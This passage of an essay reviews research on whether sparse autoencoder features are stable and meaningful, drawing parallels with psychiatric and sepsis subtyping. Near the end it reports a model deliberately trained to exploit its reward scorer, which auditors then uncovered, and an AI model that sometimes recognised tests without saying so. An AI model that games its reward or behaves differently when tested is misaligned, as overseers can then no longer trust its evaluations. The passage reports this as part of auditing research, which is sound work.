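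A similar problem affects archetypal SAEs, one of the best-known attempts to make dictionaries more stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or very close to one. In practice, they use weighted averages of 32,000 centres found by k-means. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average cosine between runs was 0.93 for archetypal SAEs and 0.54 for TopK SAEs, and both explained about 89% of the variance.

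Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the archetypal runs used the same k-means centres as their starting directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training. The ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. To separate the effect of the archetypal method from that of the shared start, they also trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared directions. The disagreement in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one pairing.

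| Version | Disagreement on images | Disagreement on text | Explained variance on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

The shared start reduced disagreement more without the archetypal constraint than with it, and the constraint also made reconstruction worse. When archetypal SAEs started from different random directions, they moved closer together during training, but less than ordinary SAEs did. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

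Brzozowski and Chung also criticise computing cosines on uncentred data. Activations often have a large mean, which makes directions near the data look alike. The average cosine between k-means centres for Pythia-160M was 0.36, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would remove this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

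These experiments are strong evidence that a shared start can produce most of the reported stability. They are weaker evidence about archetypal SAEs in general, because they cover one class of images and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings. A fairer test would compute new k-means centres from different data for each run.

### Other ways to raise agreement

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines eight SAEs into one large dictionary. In "naive bagging", the eight differ only in their starting weights. In "boosting", each SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. Across three language models, the stability score was 0.63 to 0.75 for bagging and 0.58 to 0.71 for boosting. A single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble scored 0.20 to 0.37.

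Much of this gain could come from how Gadgil and colleagues measure stability. They repeat the procedure five times and look for each feature's nearest neighbour anywhere in the other four results. For an ensemble of eight SAEs, that means searching 32 separately trained SAEs instead of four. If a feature had a 10% chance of appearing in any one SAE, it would appear in at least one of four about 34% of the time, and in at least one of 32 about 97% of the time. An ensemble is a good way to collect features that a single run might miss, but a higher score doesn't show that the individual SAEs have become more consistent. Users also have to train all eight SAEs, and Gadgil and colleagues warn that bagging can produce redundant features and boosting overly specific ones.

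Wang and colleagues propose the ordered SAE, which extends the Matryoshka design from a few nested dictionaries to as many as there are features. This puts the most useful features first. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the early features were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were so much less stable that average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. Training takes more computation, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Wang and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong order could suppress equally valid features.

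Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on large weights. On a small Pythia model, this raised the share of live features that met the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed about 90% of the dictionary. In the version they examined most closely, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a real improvement but proportionally much smaller than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that training an SAE with about 1,500 features would give similar results.

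### Truer or only more repeatable?

A rule that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would be perfectly consistent, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. Even runs that start independently can produce the same wrong answer, just as two hospitals can split patients at the same point on a bell curve that contains no real subgroups.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on artificial data, ordinary SAEs from different runs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the correct features. The runs must have made some of the same errors, because if their errors had been unrelated, they would have matched the correct features better than they matched each other. The ordered SAEs matched each other at 0.66 and the correct features at 0.81, so the method that made runs agree more also made them more accurate. But these data suited this method unusually well,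 because the correct features had a clear order from most to least common.

Archetypal SAEs also did well on a test that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects, processed them with vision models, and checked whether each object had a dictionary feature that detected it. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were about 95% accurate, compared with 81% for TopK. This is better evidence for the method than its stability score. However, the dictionaries had only 9 to 20 features, one for each object, and the task may be much harder when nobody knows how many features there should be.

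The evidence for the weight penalty is weaker. Jedryszek and Crook added features' directions to the activations while the model wrote text, and used a language model to judge whether the text moved towards the expected concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. However, they left out 115 of the 300 features from the penalised SAE because these had no valid description. If all 115 had counted as failures, the rate would have been 8%.

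Braun and colleagues show that a dictionary can also be useful without being repeatable. They trained some SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. In one layer of GPT-2, these SAEs needed about 28 active features per token to preserve the network's performance as well as an ordinary SAE did with 69. But different seeds gave quite different features, perhaps because there are many ways to produce the same output. When they also required the SAEs to reproduce the activations in later layers, the features became similar across seeds again, and the SAEs still needed only 37 active features per token. The extra requirement probably made the dictionary more faithful as well as more repeatable, since it ruled out solutions that produced the right output through different activations in later layers.

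Training SAEs with different seeds on a network with randomised weights would help show how much of their agreement depends on what the network has learned. These SAEs might also agree on many features, because common words recur in the text even if the network has learned nothing. Disagreement between seeds is ambiguous too. Gerasimov and colleagues find that features that don't return individually can still belong to a small subspace that does.

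## Could the stable structure be a continuum or a subspace?

When subtypes fail to return in new patients, some researchers conclude that the patients differ by degree rather than by type. Gerasimov and colleagues report a recurring subspace (a smaller set of dimensions within the activations) for SAEs. In both cases, something coarser than the original units seems to be stable. But a coarser description is also easier to reproduce, so it needs its own tests.

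### A patient on the boundary

Dinga and colleagues argue that dividing patients into biotypes would make predictions worse even if the two connectivity scores behind the biotypes were sound. A patient just inside biotype 1 would have a predicted chance of about 80% of improving with magnetic stimulation. If their scores changed slightly and they crossed into biotype 2, the prediction would drop to 20%. The real chance probably varies smoothly with the scores, so predicting directly from the scores should be more accurate. Doctors could still choose cut-offs for treatment, as they do for blood pressure, and adjust them as evidence accumulated.

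A score that follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome explains 25% of the outcome's variance. Cutting the score into two groups at its mean keeps only 64% of the score's variance, so the groups explain only 16% of the outcome's variance.

In the original study, adding the biotypes to the connectivity features made treatment predictions more accurate, which is some evidence for discrete biotypes. But the baseline used individual connectivity features, not the two scores, so the biotypes may have helped only as a crude version of those scores.

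The scores are also in doubt, because in the Dutch patients their correlation with symptoms fell to about zero outside the training data. The continuum therefore replicated no better than the biotypes did.

### Labels and scores in autism and sepsis

In *Functional connectivity subtypes associate robustly with ASD diagnosis*, Urchs, Tam and colleagues (2022) studied brain scans of 388 people, half of them autistic. They mapped how each of 18 brain networks connects to the rest of the brain, then, for each network, clustered people with similar maps. This gave 87 subtypes, about five per network.

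They described each person's membership in two ways. A discrete assignment puts the person in one subtype. A continuous assignment gives the person a score for every subtype, equal to the correlation between the person's map and that subtype's average map.

The discrete assignments were unstable. When the team repeated the clustering on random halves of the sample, only 22% of the people who shared a subtype with a given person in one half shared one with that person again in another. Unrelated groupings of this size would give 10–20%, depending on whether the calculation includes people missing from one of the halves.

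The intraclass correlation is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people rather than differences between scans. For the continuous scores, it was 0.46 for two scans of the same people. In another sample of 26 people, it rose from 0.57 with single scans to 0.80 with averages of four scans.

Urchs and colleagues conclude that continuous assignments are more robust than discrete ones, but they gave the discrete assignments a harder test. They tested those by deriving the subtypes again from different people, whereas for the continuous assignments they kept the subtypes fixed and scanned the same people again. When they took the subtypes from a separate dataset, the intraclass correlation was only 0.33, which they rate as poor. A fairer test would keep the subtypes fixed for both methods and measure how often a second scan changed a person's label.

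Five subtypes from five different brain networks, all less typical of autistic people, had similar maps, with a median correlation of 0.81. Urchs and colleagues had expected different networks to reveal different kinds of autism. They suggest that these subtypes reflect a single dimension, which contrasts sensory regions with regions that combine information from many sources. Across all networks, 11 subtypes were associated with an autism diagnosis. In new data, all 11 associations had the same direction but were on average only 63% as strong.

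Sepsis shows a similar pattern. When researchers applied 27 clustering schemes to 63,547 patients in six cohorts, the groups agreed only modestly between cohorts. Median normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings, ranged from 0.08 to 0.54. The correlations between measurements were much more consistent between cohorts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gave one axis for shock and another for inflammation. The researchers concluded that these axes describe sepsis better than separate types.

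But PCA finds axes in any data, just as k-means finds groups in any data. If low blood pressure and high lactate go together in every hospital, an axis that combines them will recur whether or not the patients also form types. *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis* reports that a classifier for gene-activity subtypes is robust across independent cohorts. The types could therefore still be discrete, although applying a classifier only assigns patients to subtypes that were already defined.

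### Ninety-six dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They classed 52% of features as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. More than a third fell in between.

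They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control that most seed studies lack. The share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated, though descriptions of the features could still score highly. This is good evidence that agreement between seeds depends on what the network has learned.

In the trained network, many unstable features responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. A typical unstable feature fired on words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar phrases.

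To measure how much the features matter, the team deleted random sets of them and checked the effect on the SAE's reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features fire less often, so the team deleted four times as many of them. Even so, deleting stable features did much more damage. This is partly expected, because training reduces reconstruction error, and separate runs are most likely to find the features that reduce it most. A feature with a small average effect may also still be important on the rare inputs where it fires.

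The team then asked how many dimensions the unstable features use together. They measured this by the effective rank:

ER = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, which gives the share of the directions' total spread that lies along the k-th of a set of perpendicular axes. If the directions spread equally along only ten axes, the effective rank is 10. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, unstable features had an effective rank of about 450–500, and sets of stable features of the same size had about 620.

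To see whether the subspace recurs, they calculated how much of one run's unstable directions lies within the main subspace of another's:

share = ‖Pₐ Xₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

where Xₛ contains the unstable directions from run s, and Pₐ keeps only the part that lies in the r leading dimensions of the unstable directions from run a. The subspace from one run fitted the unstable features of other runs well. A classifier that recognised unstable features by their directions also worked almost as well on a new run as on the one it was trained on, with F1 scores of about 0.7. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a recognisable region, even though their individual directions change.

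### Two dictionaries for one plane

The earlier example with three colours shows how this can happen. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). A second dictionary might contain yellow (0.5, 0.87), magenta (0.5, −0.87) and cyan (−1, 0). The closest features in the two dictionaries have a cosine of only 0.5, so none would count as a match. Yet each dictionary can rebuild every point in the plane. The first builds yellow from red plus green, and the second builds red from yellow plus magenta.

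If most inputs are pure red, green or blue, the first dictionary needs fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But if the inputs are spread evenly around the colour circle, the two dictionaries are equally good. For example, at (0.87, 0.5), halfway between red and yellow, each dictionary needs two features, with strengths of about 1.15 and 0.58. The starting weights would then determine which dictionary the SAE learns.

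Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs trained from every seed found the 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time, though the subspace they spanned was more similar than expected by chance.

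The 20 features in the plane were real, however, and the SAEs failed to isolate them. The team recovered some of them by subtracting the correctly identified features from the activations and clustering what was left. So a recurring subspace may still contain a correct set of features.

Different axes within the plane can't fully explain the low rate either. If each run had learned just three evenly spaced directions in the plane, about three-quarters of those directions would have had a match above 0.7 in another run, so many of the learned features probably pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data show one possible cause of instability and don't prove that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

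### Features that split, merge or follow a curve

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on another layer of GPT-2. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If adding a feature lowered the error, the feature captured something the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the new feature duplicated it.

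Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Others were narrower versions of features in the smallest SAE, and some seemed to combine several. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate the combinations. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

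To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. The second SAE approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more general ones. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein included parts for scientists, famous people and Germany. Many of these parts resembled features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, so some coarse structure recurs across dictionary sizes. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that its parts don't.

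A model may represent some concepts as a continuum rather than as separate directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week or a colour. In plots of the activations, the days formed a loop and the hues formed a circle. Such plots are weak evidence on their own, because a curve can appear whenever neighbouring values have similar activations. But when the team moved the activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses this structure.

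An SAE could represent a curve with a few features that are active all along it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained mixed the two approaches and used many more features than the curves had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on a particular final digit, and others carried information about the decade. Because an SAE can divide a loop at any points, two runs can divide it differently and be equally correct. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the seed dependence that other teams had found.

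They also tried to recover whole curves by grouping features that fire together or exclude each other. This method found the known curves for temperature and colour and suggested a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They consider it a workaround because features that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

### What each SAE design assumes

K-means tends to find compact, round groups. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that each SAE design, too, can isolate only concepts arranged in certain ways. In a standard SAE, a feature fires when its weighted sum of the activations is high enough, which selects everything on one side of a flat boundary. If temperature lay along a straight line from cold to hot, one feature could pick out hot and another cold, but no single feature could pick out only mild. JumpReLU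 has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the k strongest features, so whether one fires depends on the others. This lets it separate concepts that lie at different angles, but because k is fixed, it assumes that they all have the same number of dimensions.

The team's summary, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), describes tests on artificial clusters that confirm these weaknesses. The standard and JumpReLU designs did badly on a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the others, and TopK reconstructed concepts poorly when they had more than k dimensions. The team's design, SpaDE, did better on both. Its features respond to an input's distance from learned points, which resemble the centres in k-means.

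Training with different seeds can't reveal an error that comes from the dictionary's design, because every run shares the design's assumptions. In the GPT-2 experiments, under 1% of the standard design's features were unstable, compared with 10% for TopK. But at a similar level of sparsity, the standard design explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK, so the more repeatable dictionary was less accurate by this measure. Comparing designs would help show which features depend on a design's assumptions.

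### When is a recurring subspace a discovery?

A recurring subspace is informative only if it is unlikely to arise by chance. If a layer had only two neurons, any two dictionaries that could rebuild its activations would span the same plane, so their agreement would be uninformative. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 0.3% of a direction's squared length, so two runs would be very unlikely to find the same plane by chance. A random subspace of 500 dimensions contains 65%, and the effective rank of the unstable features is almost 500. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces with random ones in their artificial data, but not in GPT-2.

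Random subspaces are also too weak a comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose we trained SAEs on data from a single Gaussian with the same variances and correlations as GPT-2's activations. The data would contain no separate features, but SAEs from different seeds would probably still concentrate on the directions with the most variance. Their features could then differ between runs while spanning much the same subspace, just as two hospitals can find the same severity axis in patients with no subtypes. If the subspace recurred as strongly in the Gaussian data as in GPT-2, it would reflect only the activations' variances and correlations, which PCA could have found without an SAE.

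In patients, a continuum matters more if it predicts something that general severity doesn't. *An immune dysfunction score for stratification of patients with acute infection* describes SepstratifieR, a program that scores each patient's immune dysfunction from gene activity. Its developers trained it on 3,149 samples from sepsis patients and healthy volunteers, and report that the score improves the prediction of outcomes. The most informative comparison would be between equally ill patients with different scores.

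Researchers can also test directly whether types add anything to a continuum by predicting an outcome from the continuous scores, then adding the type labels and checking whether predictions improve in new patients. The labels should help if outcomes change abruptly at the boundary between two types, but the boundary is arbitrary if outcomes change smoothly across it.

For a subspace, researchers can similarly ask whether activations bunch around particular directions or spread evenly between them. Bunching, as with pure reds, greens and blues, would suggest individual features that a better SAE could find. If the activations spread evenly, as around the colour circle, no single dictionary is right, and researchers would do better to report the plane or curve itself.

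## What outside evidence shows that a feature matters?

A feature, curve or subspace can be stable without mattering outside the activations. To show that it matters, researchers have to connect it to something that was not used to find it, such as human labels, new data or the network's behaviour. Psychiatrists have had a similar list of checks for diagnoses since 1970.

In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence that a diagnosis identifies a distinct illness: a description of the symptoms, laboratory findings, separation from similar illnesses, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their relatives. They applied these criteria to schizophrenia, where some patients recovered much better than others. They concluded that the patients who recovered had a different illness rather than mild schizophrenia,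 partly because their relatives tended to have mood disorders instead, which a difference in severity alone would not explain.

All five kinds of evidence come from observation. Interpretability researchers can also intervene by changing one feature in a network and running the network again. The table lists four kinds of evidence for a dictionary feature, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
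|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | The feature fires on something people recognise | The match could be chance, or the feature could track something that accompanies the concept |
| Prediction on new data | The match was not chance | Many other measures might predict just as well |
| Prediction better than a simple baseline | The feature provides something that is hard to get otherwise | The network might not use the feature |
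| Intervention | Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour | Other changes of the same size might do the same |

This order isn't strict, because the stronger kinds of evidence still need a comparison. Any grouping that separates sicker sepsis patients from healthier ones will predict death. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting points could edit facts about as well as fully trained SAEs.

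### The best of 65,536 features

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 65,536 features and 200 texts, half of which are deceptive. The researcher correlates every feature with the label and reports the best one. If the features have nothing to do with deception or with each other, each correlation differs from zero only by chance, with a standard deviation of about

1 / √200 ≈ 0.07

The highest of 65,536 draws from a Gaussian distribution is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best correlation will be about

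4.3 × 0.07 ≈ 0.30

Tested on its own, a correlation of 0.30 in 200 texts has a p-value of about 0.00002. If the feature fired on half the texts, it would match the label on 65% of the 200. Someone who expected to find a deception feature could easily believe this was one.

Larger dictionaries make the problem worse, but only slowly. The best of 128 unrelated features would reach about 0.18, and the best of 4,096 about 0.25. More texts help a lot. With 20,000 of them, the best of 65,536 features would reach only about 0.03. (Real features overlap, which lowers these figures a little.)

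Held-out data removes the problem. The researcher chooses a feature using the first 200 texts, then measures its correlation on 200 others. Because the new texts didn't influence the choice, an unrelated feature has an expected correlation of zero on them and would reach 0.30 less than once in 100,000 attempts. The depression biotypes failed a similar check in the Dutch sample, where a correlation of 0.99 fell to 0.07 in left-out patients. But reusing the same held-out texts to choose among features brings the problem back. If the researcher tries ten features on them and reports the best, chance alone will give a correlation of about 0.11.

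Held-out data also can't reveal a coincidence that runs through the whole dataset. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random text from one class above a random text from the other 82% of the time. But the feature fired mainly on punctuation. In this dataset, AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. Held-out texts from the same dataset would have the same quirk, so a fair test needs texts from another source.

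### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested SAEs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They used photographs of birds, which people had labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and photographs of everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose firing best matched it by F1 score.

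Klotz and colleagues ran the same search on an SAE with untrained weights and on random activations. Both matched the labels much worse than trained SAEs did. However, the untrained SAE's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both models and both sets of images. They attribute this to chance matches, as in the calculation above, though some of it may be real, since even a random direction in CLIP's activations carries some information about the image. Either way, the untrained score is the right baseline, and they subtract it from the score of a trained SAE of the same size.

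Three measures from earlier research did worse on these controls. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or random activations, and another had the same problem on the birds. The third measures whether the SAE's code keeps similar images close together, and it gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

Klotz and colleagues then used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differed in one respect. For example, they changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a scene. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Their score is

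Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in firing for the attribute they added and Δ_rem is the change for the one they removed. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the "spotted" features switch on 60 times and off 10 times, so Δ_add is 0.5. If the "plain" features switch off 40 times and on 10 times, Δ_rem is −0.3, and the score is 0.8 out of a possible 2. For the untrained SAE and the random activations, the score was close to zero.

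A good match with the labels did not guarantee a good response to the edits. On the birds, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. One feature that matched the label "sports ball" seemed to respond to tennis in general, and fired strongly on an image with no visible ball. On the everyday scenes, SAEs that matched the labels better did not generally respond better to the edits. This is why agreement with labels is at the bottom of the table.

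The edits have weaknesses too. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same still switched on or off in about 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is quite high for a test meant to isolate one attribute. The edits also changed the image rather than the feature, so a good score shows that the feature tracks the attribute, not that the vision model uses it.

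### Can features beat a simple probe?

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations to detect, for example, whether a prompt is harmful. Researchers usually use logistic regression on all the neurons, which takes little compute and needs no SAE. If an SAE has already separated the network's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of the SAE's features might need fewer training examples or be less affected by misleading ones.

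Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes trained on 16 or 128 SAE features with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added.

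With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the methods to choose from slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal. When some of the labels were wrong, they did no better than logistic regression in direct comparisons.

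Earlier work at Anthropic, which combined features from every token in a text, had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also used every token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved how the ordinary probes combined tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

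SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. We learn more about the feature from this test than from the average scores, because a feature for the concept of a living room should have worked in both languages.

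Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the ones used for training. Partly because of this, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. The two studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent.

In a more favourable result, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the labels were wrong. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did much better than logistic regression. That makes sense because logistic regression learns from the labels, including the wrong ones, while the SAE was trained without them. But logistic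 regression could also find many of the labelling errors, and the methods were about equally accurate across all the sentences.

These comparisons are good evidence that current SAEs are seldom the best tool for building a probe, but weaker evidence that the features aren't real. Logistic regression can use the labels to find almost any useful direction in the activations, so even a perfect dictionary might not beat it by much. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same point and suggest testing probes on networks whose true features are known.

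### Steering and its baselines

Interventions provide more direct evidence that a network uses a feature. To steer a language model, researchers fix a feature at a chosen strength α while the model writes. They also add back whatever part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct, so in the notation used earlier, the new activations are

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Steering therefore just moves the activations along the feature's direction dᵢ. Researchers can move them along any other direction in the same way, so a comparison is easy to set up.

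*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept such as baseball. Another language model rates the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't succeed by repeating "baseball" endlessly, since that would get a fluency rating of 0.

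SAEs did worse than several simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison for someone who wants to control a model, but comparing a feature with other directions is more informative about whether the feature is real.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of their features. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for features that fired often on posts with a particular tag and rarely on others, and kept only those that also scored well on a measure of how strongly a feature affects the model's output. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's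 score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but was still worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that SAEs contain more useful steering directions than the first benchmark suggested. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, so they tested concepts that the SAE was likely to handle well. They also chose the best strength for each feature separately, whereas the original benchmark used one setting for all of them. Their method also needs labelled posts, which removes part of the appeal of an unsupervised method. They did guard against chance results from tuning by adjusting their settings on one layer and seven Stack Exchange sites, and keeping another layer and four more sites for the final test.

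Some features fire on a concept but have little effect on what the model writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model, though it describes the work as preliminary. If this holds up, it would help explain why a feature with a good description can be useless for steering.

An intervention is stronger evidence when researchers predict a specific effect in advance, as one could for the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues removed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran a more exact test of this kind in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", which it usually completes with "Anna". Three facts about the sentence matter for this task: who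 receives the ball, whose name appears twice, and which name comes first.

They used these facts as labels to build a supervised dictionary, with directions for each name and each order, which showed how well a dictionary could do. They then tried to change one fact, such as the recipient's name, by swapping a few SAE features for those from a sentence in which that fact was different. Ideally, this would change the output as much as replacing the whole activation vector would, and in the same way. The number of features matters because swapping enough of them amounts to replacing the whole vector.

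The SAEs had features that clearly corresponded to the three facts, but these features controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. Some SAEs split an either-or fact, such as the order of the names, into many features without a clear meaning. Others missed a fact because another fact produced slightly larger activations. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind could change a fact with fewer edits than SAEs trained on general web text. This is one task in one small model, but it shows that interpretable features can give only partial control, even when we know which facts the model needs.

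### Planting something to find

Researchers can create an answer key by training a model to have a particular property, then ask people who don't know about the property to investigate the model. Medical researchers do something similar when they infect animals with known bacteria and check whether the expected form of sepsis appears.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, and three found the hidden objective using methods that included SAEs. This is one of the best results for SAEs because the teams had to discover the problem rather than confirm it. But semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also worked well, so the result doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

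*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with written descriptions. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents with baseline tools. They could succeed even without seeing the model's training data, so it is unlikely that they had found the answer there.

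The same team used the descriptions to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the team had no known answer to check against and looked for support from other methods. The planted test makes such findings more credible, but not certain. A hidden objective trained into a model may leave stronger traces than a problem that develops by accident. A successful audit also shows only that a method can find the one property researchers planted, and gives little evidence about how many others it would miss.

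### Is it enough for a feature to be useful?

Some researchers now care less about whether a decomposition is correct than about what they can do with it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. Hennig takes a similar view of clusters.

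The main advantage of this approach is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. They can check whether a probe catches harmful prompts, even though no one has a list of Gemma's true features to check against. They can also compare SAEs fairly with methods that aren't designed to find a network's units, such as logistic regression.

But a feature's success at one task is weak evidence about the rest of the network. A company could use the "living room" feature to sort English property adverts, and it would work very well. If the feature did not activate on a French advert, though, the network might still have represented a living room. Overlooking such a representation would be more serious with a feature for deception. If the feature caught 95% of known cases, it would be good at detecting similar cases, but its failure to activate on a new kind of input would not show that the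 model was being honest. That conclusion requires evidence that the network has no other way to represent deception. SAEs are poorly suited to providing this evidence because they can miss rare features and find different ones in each training run.

A feature's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. Even if a feature outperforms every probe today, a new probe might outperform it next year without any change in the feature or the network. So outperforming a baseline is a reason to use a feature now, but it isn't a lasting fact about what the network represents.

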